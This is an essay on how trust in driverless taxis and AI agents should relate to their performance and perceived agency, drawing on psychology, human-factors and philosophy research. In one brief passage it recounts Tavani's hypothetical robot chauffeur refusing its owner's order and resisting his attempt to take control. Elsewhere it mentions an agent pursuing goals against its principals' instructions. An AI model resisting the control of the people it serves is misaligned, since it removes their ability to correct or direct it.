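# Trust in autonomous systems and how it should change with their perceived agency

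## What it means to trust a machine and to see it as an agent

Trust in autonomous systems is people's willingness to depend on machines that act without step-by-step instructions. Self-driving cars are the best-known example. A newer one is the AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step computer tasks, such as booking a trip, with little human direction. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers study how people come to trust such systems and when they should. Much of their disagreement is about agency, and whether trust should change when a machine seems to think, plan and choose, or when it really does.

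A first ride in a driverless taxi introduces most of the concepts. R Street Institute's *The robots are here. One safely drove me around the block* describes the first ride of Marc Hyden, who had written about autonomous vehicle policy for years. In Denver, the driverless taxi company Waymo planned to start rides by the end of 2026. *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* (Metzger, 2026) reports on a preview ride that August, and *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) explains to future riders why they should not grab the steering wheel. The car arrives with nobody in the driver's seat, and after the passenger gets in, it pulls out into traffic. Until the trip ends, the passenger's safety depends on a machine that they do not steer and mostly cannot check.

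### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. The taxi passenger fits nearly all of this definition, since the passenger has something to lose, expects to arrive in one piece and has little control. But it is doubtful whether the taxi counts as the other party. Mayer and colleagues were writing about people at work, and they restricted their definition to a party "perceived to act and react with volition". They pointed out that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to trust.

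It is unclear whether a driverless taxi is more like a colleague or the weather, but research on automation mostly doesn't restrict trust to people. John Lee and Katrina See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the most widely adopted definition in its field. In this broad sense, trust is willingness to be vulnerable to what a person or system does because one expects it to go well.

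Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of those responsible for it, that make trust in it warranted. For a self-driving taxi, these include how dependably it detects a cyclist at dusk and whether the operator maintains the sensors and admits to crashes. Reliance is the observable act of letting the system do the task or following its advice.

A passenger may take a driverless taxi they do not trust because the last train has gone and the alternative costs twice as much. Someone else may trust the taxis but not use them because they live outside the area served. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review in Nature Reviews Psychology, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe evidence of both patterns. Many studies have found people who report trusting an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious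 or because the risk looks high. There is less evidence of people using AI they do not trust. In one cross-cultural study, people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they revised their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. Everett and colleagues warn policymakers against treating use of AI as proof that the public trusts or accepts it.

Falling asleep in a robotaxi is a fairly complete form of reliance, because the passenger can no longer object to what the car does, but it doesn't necessarily show trust. In The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026), Ditto Kasendar remembers soft music playing as the taxi took him home late at night from a friend's birthday party. His next memory is of Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK. It was late, and tired people also fall asleep on buses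 whose drivers they have never assessed.

Mayer and colleagues use a threshold to explain why people don't always act on their trust. A person compares their level of trust with the level of risk they perceive in the situation, and takes the risk only if the trust is greater. A rider may therefore take a self-driving car around the block but refuse to send a child to school in it, even though their opinion of the car is the same in both cases.

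### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is for the task. Overtrust is more trust than the system warrants, and undertrust is less.

Suppose a car drives itself while its owner watches the road, and it makes a mistake that needs correcting once in every 100 trips. An owner who expects one mistake in 10,000 trips overtrusts it. Over 500 trips, that owner expects almost no mistakes but will meet about five, quite possibly while looking at a phone. An owner who expects a mistake on every fifth trip undertrusts the car and may well stop using it. An owner with calibrated trust expects one in 100. But trust that matches the average can still be wrong in particular conditions. If the car errs once in 1,000 trips on dry motorways and once in 20 in snow, an owner who expects one in 100 everywhere undertrusts it in good weather and overtrusts it in bad.

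Calibration concerns how accurate a person's expectation of a system is. The decision to rely on the system also depends on the stakes. One error in 100 is tolerable in a program that picks music but not in a car that nobody is watching.

Walker and colleagues and Everett and colleagues both take calibrated trust as the proper goal and criticize work that treats more trust as better. Calibration is harder to measure than to define, and according to Walker and colleagues, researchers on automated driving more often judge it than quantify it. They count a driver who gets ready to take over shortly before a takeover request is likely as well calibrated, and a driver who distrusts a car that drives safely and obeys the law as badly calibrated, without putting trust and reliability on a common scale.

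### Supervised automation and driverless services

What a person has to trust a car to do depends on who is supposed to be watching the road. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Two of them matter most here. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while a human driver watches for hazards and steps in when necessary. This is supervised automation. At Level 4 the system does all of the driving within set limits, such as a particular area or type of road, and if something fails it brings the car to a safe condition without help. The person inside is a passenger with no duty to watch or respond. A driverless service such as Waymo's works this way. (Level 3 lies between them: the person may look away from the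 road but must take over on request.)

Kasendar's nap was therefore within the rules. A driver who napped in a Level 2 car would leave the road unwatched. In supervised automation, drivers show their trust from minute to minute by how closely they pay attention, and those who overtrust the car become inattentive. In a driverless taxi, the passenger's main decision is whether to get in.

SAE International states that its levels of driving automation describe how a design divides the work between person and machine, and that a Level 4 system is therefore not "better" than a Level 2 system. Manufacturers assign the levels according to what they intend the system to do, and no test can conclusively verify the result. Passengers can learn from a Level 4 label that they are not expected to drive, but they could easily misread it as a grade of how well the car drives.

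### Ability, benevolence and integrity

According to Mayer and colleagues, people judge how trustworthy someone is by that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the relevant domain. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, and too little of any one can undermine trust. For example, a would-be mentor at work may be skilled and honest but have no particular attachment to a junior employee. The employee might hesitate to confess a mistake to this mentor, who could use the information to benefit the company at the employee's expense.

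Predictability alone is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes anyone who brings bad news is predictable, but employees respond by keeping bad news to themselves. Ability at one task also does not carry over to another, so Mayer and colleagues held that the question "Do you trust them?" needs to specify what they are being trusted to do.

Ability applies easily to the taxi. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes, which are complaints about ability. Integrity applies fairly well, at least to the operator, which may or may not be honest about its safety record. Benevolence is harder to apply, because the company sells rides for money and it is unclear what it would mean for the car to wish its passenger well.

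People still worry about intentions when there is no driver, however, and a company can use that worry to its advantage. Chemello (2026), in *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis*, reported with some distaste that Waymo was advertising on the bet that women will feel safer in a driverless taxi. That appeal comes from the absence of a stranger whose intentions the passenger would have to judge, so it does not require the software to drive better than a person.

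Everett and colleagues similarly divide trust in AI into performance trust, which concerns whether a system is reliable and capable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. As they define it, moral trust requires only that people treat a machine as something they can assess in moral terms, not that it have good will or a conscience. The researchers cite autonomous weapons, which could be more efficient but which people strongly distrust, largely because people see them as less moral than human soldiers. Walker and colleagues, by contrast, define trust in automated driving as road users' subjective evaluation of a vehicle's ability to drive safely, which leaves out benevolence and integrity.

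The narrower definition may suit cars better than it suits other machines. In a meta-analysis that Everett and colleagues cite, performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI examined, but it mattered relatively more for automated vehicles and general algorithms than for chatbots and social robots. Another study, covering 20 systems, found that performance was the stronger indicator of trust for Google Maps and morality the stronger one for autonomous killer drones. Moral considerations still affect how people judge cars. Everett and colleagues report that people place more trust in self-driving cars that protect their passengers than in those that protect pedestrians. Mayer and colleagues defined benevolence as good will toward the person who trusts, which roughly fits a prospective passenger's preference for the car that protects passengers, though a pedestrian might see it differently.

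All of these judgements are inferences. Everett and colleagues observe that engineers can make a system safe but cannot program anyone to trust it, because people form an impression of the system from limited information, as they do with strangers. That impression can be wrong, so a trustworthy system may seem untrustworthy, or the reverse. One questionnaire that researchers widely use to measure trust includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" without separating them, so two people can reach the same score for different reasons.

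### Perceived agency and the agency a system has

A tool can have ability, but benevolence and integrity seem to require something that has a mind or that people take to have one. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) supplied the scheme that much later research uses to study how people attribute minds. The researchers collected 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked respondents to compare the characters in pairs (78 comparisons) on one mental capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain, or on one personal judgement. They covered 18 capacities and looked for those whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters.

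The capacities fell into two groups. Experience, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others. Agency consisted of self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Respondents saw God as having much agency and little experience. They also rated Kismet higher on agency than on experience, placing its agency between a chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, and its experience at about the same level as the dead woman's.

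The two dimensions also relate to different moral judgements. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with its perceived agency (r = 0.82) and weakly with its perceived experience (r = 0.22). How painful respondents would find it to harm the character correlated weakly with agency (r = 0.26) and strongly with experience (r = 0.85). Gray and colleagues concluded that people link agency to responsibility and experience to rights. Thirteen characters is a small sample for such correlations. Other psychologists have proposed models with one, three or five dimensions, although researchers have found the two-dimensional structure again in work on robots.

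People rate some current machines higher than others on these scales. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 Americans rate a selection of 26 entities, including 14 AI systems, from 0 to 100. They measured agency by asking how far each entity could plan and work towards goals, and how far it could exercise self-control. A rock averaged 4 and an adult human 94. The AI systems averaged from 22, for a robot puppy, to 39, for Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. A Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored near the top of that range, and its score did not differ significantly from a chicken's.

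The Tesla averaged 55 on moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. This was the highest score of any AI system and not statistically different from a chimpanzee's. Participants gave it this score even though its description mentioned "human supervision", meaning that a person remained in charge of the car. The score may be high partly because a car can so obviously kill someone. Cicero ranked first on agency but relatively low on moral agency, so participants were not simply inferring responsibility from the ability to plan.

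Such ratings measure perceived agency, or how far people see a system as able to think, plan and choose. They describe the people doing the rating, not whether the car actually has agency. Not everyone accepts this distinction, and Gray and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that minds are in the eye of the beholder. But there is good reason to keep the distinction when considering trust, because a passenger's impression of the car does not change what the car will do at the next junction.

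It is easy to attribute purposes to machines. People say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees, but describing it as a switch works just as well. Attributing a goal is more useful when a system reaches the same end by different means as circumstances change, because someone who knows the goal can then predict behaviour that no engineer specified case by case. A driverless taxi that meets a closed street plans another route to the same address, while a shuttle on a fixed loop stops and waits. The taxi has some agency in this limited sense, whatever its passengers think of it. It would have much more if it could choose its own goals, or keep pursuing one against the instructions of the people it works for.

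By this last measure, SAE International considers "autonomous" a misnomer for automated driving, because autonomy in law means self-government and even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. Obedience is the stronger reason. The point about algorithms is weak, since a program could pursue a goal around every obstacle and still run on algorithms. SAE's definition of the driving task also excludes strategic decisions about whether, when and where to go. It covers manoeuvring in traffic and the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane. In an automated taxi, for example, the passenger chooses the destination and the system handles the traffic.

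AI agents shift that boundary, because a person who gives one an assignment states the goal and leaves many of the intermediate aims to the software. Ladak and colleagues included an agent called AgentGPT in their study, which they described to participants as able to reach complex goals by breaking instructions down into subtasks. A person who trusts such an agent relies on it to choose suitable aims as well as to carry out each step competently.

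People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about what agency should mean for trust. Four views divide most of the ground.

- On the performance view, trust should follow a system's measured performance, and perceived agency matters only if it predicts that performance.
- On the reliance-only view, people can rely on machines, but they owe trust only to the people and institutions behind them.
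- On the agent-like design view, designers should make capable machines seem like agents, so that people trust them as much as they deserve.
- On the aims view, the more of an agent a system is, the more trust in it must rest on what it aims at as well as on its skill.

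## The view that trust should follow measured performance

The view that trust in a machine should follow how well it works grew out of human-factors research, the study of how people operate aircraft, ships, factories and other complex equipment. Researchers in this field have long had to explain why some operators leave a faulty machine in charge and others switch off a good one.

### Misuse and disuse

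In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described these failures as misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how well people will perform the rest of it. Abuse can encourage operators to misuse or disuse the machine.

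*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both too much and too little trust. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

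Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers forget how rare the hazard is. A collision warning might sound for 99 of every 100 real hazards and only 2 of every 100 harmless moments. If one moment in 1,000 is hazardous, 100,000 moments will produce 99 correct warnings and 1,998 false ones. About 95% of the warnings are false, so a driver who starts to ignore them is responding sensibly to the alarm's performance. The driver will now miss the real hazards too, but the fault lies in the threshold the designer set for the alarm.

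Lee and See wanted operators' trust to match what the automation can do. Besides general overtrust and distrust, they described two kinds of mismatch. Trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, as when a driver trusts a car that errs daily almost as much as one that errs yearly. Trust has poor specificity when it ignores differences between a system's functions or between situations. For example, a driver might trust a car's steering because its brakes are good.

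A trusting disposition does not necessarily cause misuse of automation. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggested, as an idea for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

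### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See grouped the information people use to decide whether to trust automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its reliability and record. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as intended. These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' model.

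The match is loosest for benevolence. Lee and See wrote that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, so an operator can learn its purpose from a written description. But they added that people may attribute motives to automation as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human characteristics such as speech.

A defender of the performance view can treat process and purpose as evidence about performance that nobody has measured yet. A car's record of smooth motorway driving is weak evidence of how it will cope with a farm track. But an owner who knows that engineers designed the system for motorways, or that it steers by lane markings, can expect trouble on the track without trying it. Lee and See describe inferences of this sort between performance, process and purpose.

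On their account, trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile, which is less helpful to the performance view. Research on relationships between people suggests that trust lasts better when it rests on understanding the other person's motives than when it rests on reliable performance alone. But trust can be durable without being accurate. If a software update has doubled a car's error rate, its owner is better off with trust that falls quickly.

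### Warranted trust

Trust can match trustworthiness by luck. A rider who trusts a safe taxi because its seats are comfortable has the right amount of trust, but would have trusted a dangerous taxi with the same seats just as much. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) excludes such luck by defining trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in trustworthiness would change the trust. The paper also holds that when people trust a system, they always trust it to keep to a particular "contract", such as giving correct answers or treating people of different races equally.

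The researchers' main example is a program with a high-quality interface. Good interfaces and good predictions often go together, because a project with a large budget can pay for both. But a user who trusts the program because of its interface would still trust it if its predictions were made worse, so that trust is unwarranted even if the program is excellent. To measure how much trust is warranted, the researchers proposed measuring people's trust, making the system worse (or replacing it with one that is always right), and then measuring trust again. A larger change means that more of the original trust was warranted.

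Users can seldom run this experiment themselves, so they often depend on other people's measurements. Jacovi and Miller describe trust based on a system's behaviour as essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. The test conditions have to resemble those the user will meet, and the score has to measure what the user cares about. Crash statistics from a warm, dry city are good evidence of how safe driverless taxis are there, but weaker evidence of how safe they are in Denver in January.

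Jacovi and Miller count automation as AI only when its user attributes intentions to it, and they suggest that trust in other automation could be called reliance. Perceived agency therefore affects the name they give to a person's attitude to a machine, but it does not make that attitude warranted.

### When to check the machine

Whether to check a machine's work on a task depends on the chance q that the machine makes an error, the loss L from an unchecked error, and the effort c of checking, measured in the same units as L. Someone who never checks loses q × L per task on average, while someone who always checks spends c per task and loses nothing more if the check catches and corrects every error. In that case, checking is worthwhile when q × L is greater than c.

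Suppose an AI agent books business trips, a wrong booking costs $1,000, and checking a booking takes $5 worth of the traveller's time. If the agent gets one booking in 100 wrong (q = 0.01), errors cost an average of $10 per unchecked booking, so the $5 check is worth it. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong (q = 0.001), they cost only $1, and checking costs $4 more than it saves. Checking breaks even at an error rate of c/L, or one wrong booking in 200.

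The same sums give the cost of misuse and disuse. A traveller who believes the error rate is one in 1,000 when it is one in 100 will skip the checks and lose an extra $5 a trip. A traveller who makes the opposite mistake will check needlessly and lose $4 a trip. But someone who believes the rate is one in 1,000 when it is one in 400 loses nothing, because checking does not pay at either rate. Calibration matters most near the break-even point and when a misjudgement crosses it.

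Few people catch every error. If a person catches a fraction d of errors, checking is worthwhile when d × q × L is greater than c. A tired traveller who spots 40% of wrong bookings saves $4 a trip by checking the less reliable agent, which is less than the $5 cost of checking.

The possible losses in driving are so large that the break-even error rate is very low. If a serious error costs $1 million and watching the road for one trip takes $5 worth of effort, watching is worthwhile unless such errors occur on fewer than one in 200,000 trips, assuming that the driver would catch them. A driver should therefore keep supervising a car that almost never errs, even though its good behaviour makes it tempting to look away. A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot supervise the car and can only compare the expected loss from the ride with that from a bus or a taxi with a human driver.

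### Perceived agency as a cue

Agency does not appear in the checking rule. Learning that a booking agent has a name, a cheerful voice or a talent for planning should affect a traveller's decision to check only by changing their estimate of q.

People cannot observe a system's trustworthiness directly, so they estimate it from cues such as an accuracy figure, a company logo or a colleague's opinion. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, based their model of this process on psychological accounts of how people judge each other's personalities, which also have to be inferred from cues. Someone might decide, for example, that a talkative person in colourful clothes is an extravert.

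For an accurate judgement, a cue must be relevant, meaning it correlates with actual trustworthiness, and available to the user. The user must also detect it and give it the right weight, which the researchers call cue utilization. For instance, the quality of a system's training data may be highly relevant, but users often have no access to it. If the maker publishes the details behind an inconspicuous link, the cue is available but many users will not detect it.

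Human-like features are useful evidence of a system's reliability only as far as they correlate with it, and often they don't. Designers can make any system seem human, whatever it can do. Schlicker and colleagues point out that human-likeness may therefore be unrelated to trustworthiness, even though people often use it and it strongly affects their judgement. If booking agents make one error in 100 bookings with or without voices, hearing a voice should not change how much a user trusts them. If the agents with voices made only one error in 1,000, hearing a voice would be a good reason to stop checking.

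Some signs of agency are better evidence of performance than others. A driverless taxi that finds its way around a closed street has done part of its job, but the name its company gave it is no evidence of how well it drives.

The checking rule and Jacovi and Miller's definition differ on cues that correlate with performance without depending on it. For a traveller making a single booking, a good interface is useful evidence if it usually accompanies accurate software, but trust based on the interface is still unwarranted on their definition. Their stricter standard makes more sense over time. Once companies learn that users reward attractive interfaces and pleasant voices, makers of poor systems can add them too, and the correlation will weaken. An honestly measured error rate improves only if the system does. Companies can still falsify the measurements, and Schlicker and colleagues cite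 the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a deliberately deceptive cue.

People can also give relevant cues the wrong weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that a few personal experiences influence lay users more than large-scale test results do. But an agent that gets one booking in 100 wrong has an 82% chance of completing 20 bookings without a mistake, compared with 98% for an agent that gets one in 1,000 wrong. Twenty good bookings are therefore weak evidence of which agent the traveller has.

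Good test results may not apply equally to everyone. In an example from the same researchers, a program identifies skin cancer with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both require 90% accuracy, only the first should trust the program. A single average would not show this difference.

### Whether there is always a right answer

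*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) describes calibrated trust as a goal that trust researchers widely share. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews recent economic experiments and concludes that trust in AI is best understood as "calibrated reliance". Irlenbusch adds that people who refuse to use an AI system are not always irrational, since they may object on grounds of agency or dignity. A low error rate would not answer that objection.

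Michaela Benk, who was first author on the *Twenty-Four Years* review, has since criticized how widely researchers apply the idea. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The left path is indeed shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but that did not settle whether to take the shorter path, wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

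Benk and Sokol argue that calibration presupposes a way to judge whether the AI's output is correct. They say it also presupposes a stable standard, although an AI system may change what its user believes or wants. Finally, it presupposes a fixed decision problem with known goals and options, which decision theorists call a small world. In a large world, people do not know all the possible states and consequences, and may be unable to find them out. The statistician Leonard Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory of maximizing expected utility to large worlds. His objection also applies to the checking rule, which is a simple application of that theory.

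Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful in small worlds. For large ones, they want AI tools to help people work out their goals, their options and how to decide, instead of only offering a recommendation to accept or reject.

An alternative is to define the decision problem more carefully. Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following the AI when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) start from a contradiction in this definition. People who do better with AI advice than without it, but worse than the AI alone, seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers applying the definition have found that these people lose most by accepting wrong advice, which suggests they rely on it too much.

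Guo and colleagues assign a payoff to each outcome and compare people's scores with a benchmark, the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available information in each case. Their baseline is the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever does better overall. They define a person's level of reliance as the probability that the person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. People can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss), or by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

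For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. Someone who always followed the AI would score 70. An ideal decision-maker would follow it on exactly those 70 questions and score 100. The person also follows the AI on 70 questions, but it is right on only 50 of them. On the other 30, the person's own answer is right 10 times, for a total score of 60. The person relied on the AI at the ideal rate and still did worse than someone who always followed it.

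Guo and colleagues found large discrimination loss in data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with AI advice. These participants did better than either people or the AI alone. They relied on the AI somewhat too much, which lowered their performance slightly, but following it on the wrong questions lowered it far more.

This complicates the performance view, because users need to know how q varies from case to case as well as the average error rate. Jacovi and Miller similarly argue that even if a program is right only half the time, users can have good reason to trust it on the kinds of case it tends to get right, provided an explanation shows them which those are.

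Benk and Sokol reply that the framework of Guo and colleagues works only when somebody has already settled the decision problem. They are right about this limit, since the framework treats each decision as a choice between the person's recommendation and the AI's, which its creators acknowledge does not suit every real case. Two of them, Jessica Hullman and Jason Hartline, also worked on *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), which describes extrapolation from a controlled experiment to the real world as "a leap of faith". But the framework answers part of the objection, because nobody has to know the right answer when making the decision as long as someone can score the outcome afterwards.

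### Driving and open-ended tasks

Much of driving comes close to a small world. The passenger supplies the destination, and almost everyone agrees that collisions, injuries and long delays are bad, so companies and regulators can count them and estimate error rates. People disagree about how to weigh a passenger's safety against a pedestrian's, and the rarest events are hard to estimate, but people can still compare one car with another. The decision to set out in a snowstorm is more like the hiker's, because it depends on how much the trip matters and what else the traveller could do.

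Someone who asks an AI agent for the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on a given date can check the answer in a few minutes, but a request for a good holiday has no correct answer to check against. The agent chooses which options to show, and a traveller who has spent an hour looking at beach hotels may end up wanting a beach holiday. If the traveller later rates the trip highly, the rating partly reflects a preference that the agent helped to create.

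The checking rule still works for the dates, prices and passport requirements. It is hard to give q a value for the holiday as a whole, because nobody has agreed what would count as an error. Checking also takes more work, because the traveller may have to plan another holiday to find out whether the agent missed a better one.

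## The view that only people and institutions can be trusted

A passenger who compares the error rates of two driverless taxis still depends on the companies that measured those rates. On the reliance-only view, the passenger can trust only those companies and the people who run and inspect them. The passenger relies on the taxi itself as people rely on lifts.

A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre distinguishes the view that only people and institutions can be trusted from the common complaint that AI makes too many mistakes. If AI is unreliable, cautious distrust is appropriate, though better engineering could presumably make that distrust unnecessary. But if AI is a tool, and tools are the wrong kind of thing to trust or distrust, better engineering will not make it trustworthy. On this view, a driverless taxi that never crashed would be perfectly reliable but still not trustworthy.

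### Betrayal and disappointment

The distinction between trust and reliance owes most to the philosopher Annette Baier. In *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986), she observed that she could not always guard her stamp collection, so she often had to leave such things with other people, presumably ones she trusted. Those people can betray her, whereas someone who merely relies on a thing can properly feel no more than disappointment when it fails. A shelf that gives way and breaks a vase causes the owner a loss, but a friend who promised to look after the vase and then sells it also wrongs the owner.

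Baier's best-known example concerns Immanuel Kant, who supposedly took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours in Königsberg could tell the time by it. They relied on him as they would on a clock. If he had stayed in bed one afternoon, a neighbour who missed an appointment would have had no complaint against him, because he had never agreed to keep time for anyone. One can therefore rely on a person without trusting them.

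The argument depends on which feelings are warranted, not on which ones people have, since people do get angry at printers. Philosophers who distinguish trust from reliance disagree about what turns reliance into trust. Baier thought it was the assumption that the other person has good will. Katherine Hawley proposed instead that to trust someone is to rely on them to meet a commitment. On her account, Kant's neighbours neither trusted nor distrusted him, because he had made no commitment to them.

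### Ryan's argument against trustworthy AI

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this distinction to AI most fully. It divides trust into five parts. The person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes that party is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it fails. They may also feel betrayed by a failure, and they have some view of the other party's motives.

Philosophers differ over whether trust depends on motives and the possibility of betrayal. What Ryan calls the rational account treats trust as a prediction, in which neither matters. The affective account requires the trusted party to act from good will and be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. The normative account requires the trusted party to have a commitment to the person who trusts it, and to be a suitable target for blame if it breaks that commitment.

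A self-driving car can meet the first three conditions, since a passenger can be confident in a competent car that could still injure them. Ryan argues that the car fails the affective account because it feels nothing and so cannot care that the passenger depends on it, and that it fails the normative account because nobody can hold it morally responsible. It satisfies the rational account, but he considers this reliance rather than trust.

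Ryan argues against the rational account with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour accurately, so the rational account implies that they can trust him, which Ryan thinks is plainly wrong.

A supporter of the performance view could reply that the employer's motive matters only as evidence of how he would behave if the law changed or he thought nobody would find out. To show that motives matter in themselves, the example would need an employer whose fear was certain never to fade. Many people would still hesitate to call him trustworthy, but the intuition is weaker. It also concerns a man who could have cared about his employees and doesn't, so it may not apply to a machine that could not care about anyone.

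Ryan also discusses a story in which the philosopher Herman Tavani imagines owning an autonomous car with a humanlike robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, but the robot refuses to drive through a red light and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal because its programming prevented it from acting differently.

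Ryan restricted his argument to narrow AI, systems built for specific or limited tasks, and regarded more general systems as speculative. AI agents now handle a much wider range of work, and descriptions of AI as carrying out pre-defined responses fit them badly. But his main premises concern feeling and responsibility, and an agent does not acquire either just by handling more kinds of tasks.

The affective account casts doubt on trust in institutions as well as machines, because a company has no feelings of its own. Ryan notes that philosophers disagree about whether people trust an organization itself or only the people in it. The normative account better explains why companies might qualify for trust when machines do not, since a company can make a promise, answer questions about it and pay compensation for breaking it. The argument for trusting the taxi company but not the taxi therefore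 depends mostly on responsibility.

### Who answers for the machine

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns and acts on its own, nobody, including its maker, has enough control over it to be fairly blamed for what it does. Ryan replies that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe, however independently those products behave. He writes that if a fault in the decision-making system of a Level 4 or 5 car caused a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility because the car was autonomous. He accepts that this may make companies more cautious about what they release, and thinks that it should.

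Ryan fears that calling AI trustworthy will help companies escape this responsibility. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) contains a similar warning about assigning responsibility to things that cannot bear it. The danger is real, but using the word "trustworthy" is not enough to create it. A patient can trust a surgeon and still sue the hospital, and a manufacturer would remain liable for a car's brakes even if people could trust the car.

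Ryan's main target was the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a group of 52 experts wrote for the European Commission and published in April 2019. The guidelines call for the technology to be trustworthy, as well as the organizations and people around it. One member of the group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, criticized them that month in the German newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. In extracts published as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also calls the guidelines a compromise he is not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject.

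Metzinger's second charge, a political one, is that talk of trustworthy AI is decoration for a large-scale investment strategy. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on passages that the group left out, shared his disappointment and agreed that industry was using ethical debates to gain time. The political charge could be true even if the conceptual one is false, and a company could use the phrase "reliable AI" for the same purpose.

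His best argument is that good, robust AI can help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. A face-recognition system that never makes a mistake is very useful to a government that wants to find its critics. Reducing the system's errors makes matters worse for those critics, and the only trust that could protect them is trust in whoever operates it.

### How a voice can hide a company

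Most critics of trustworthy AI only recommend a different word, but Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* (2024), try to explain why people use the word "trust". They discuss an American couple who sued Google after Google Maps directed them through a dangerous neighbourhood in South Africa, where attackers robbed and seriously injured them. Navigation apps do not promise protection from crime, but the couple, like many users, seem to have expected more than a fast route.

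The researchers trace such expectations to three features of voice assistants:

- A single voice plays music, gives directions and answers medical questions, so users find it hard to say exactly what they are relying on it to do.
- Companies design the assistants for conversation and a sense of intimacy, and users can often choose a voice or accent they find comforting.
- The assistants usually give answers without any sign of how uncertain they are, which leaves the user to accept or reject them whole.

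Stamatiou and Karakonstantis argue that users treat the assistant sometimes as an object and sometimes as a social partner. They also worry that people will attribute agency and moral status to it too early, which could leave nobody clearly responsible for harm.

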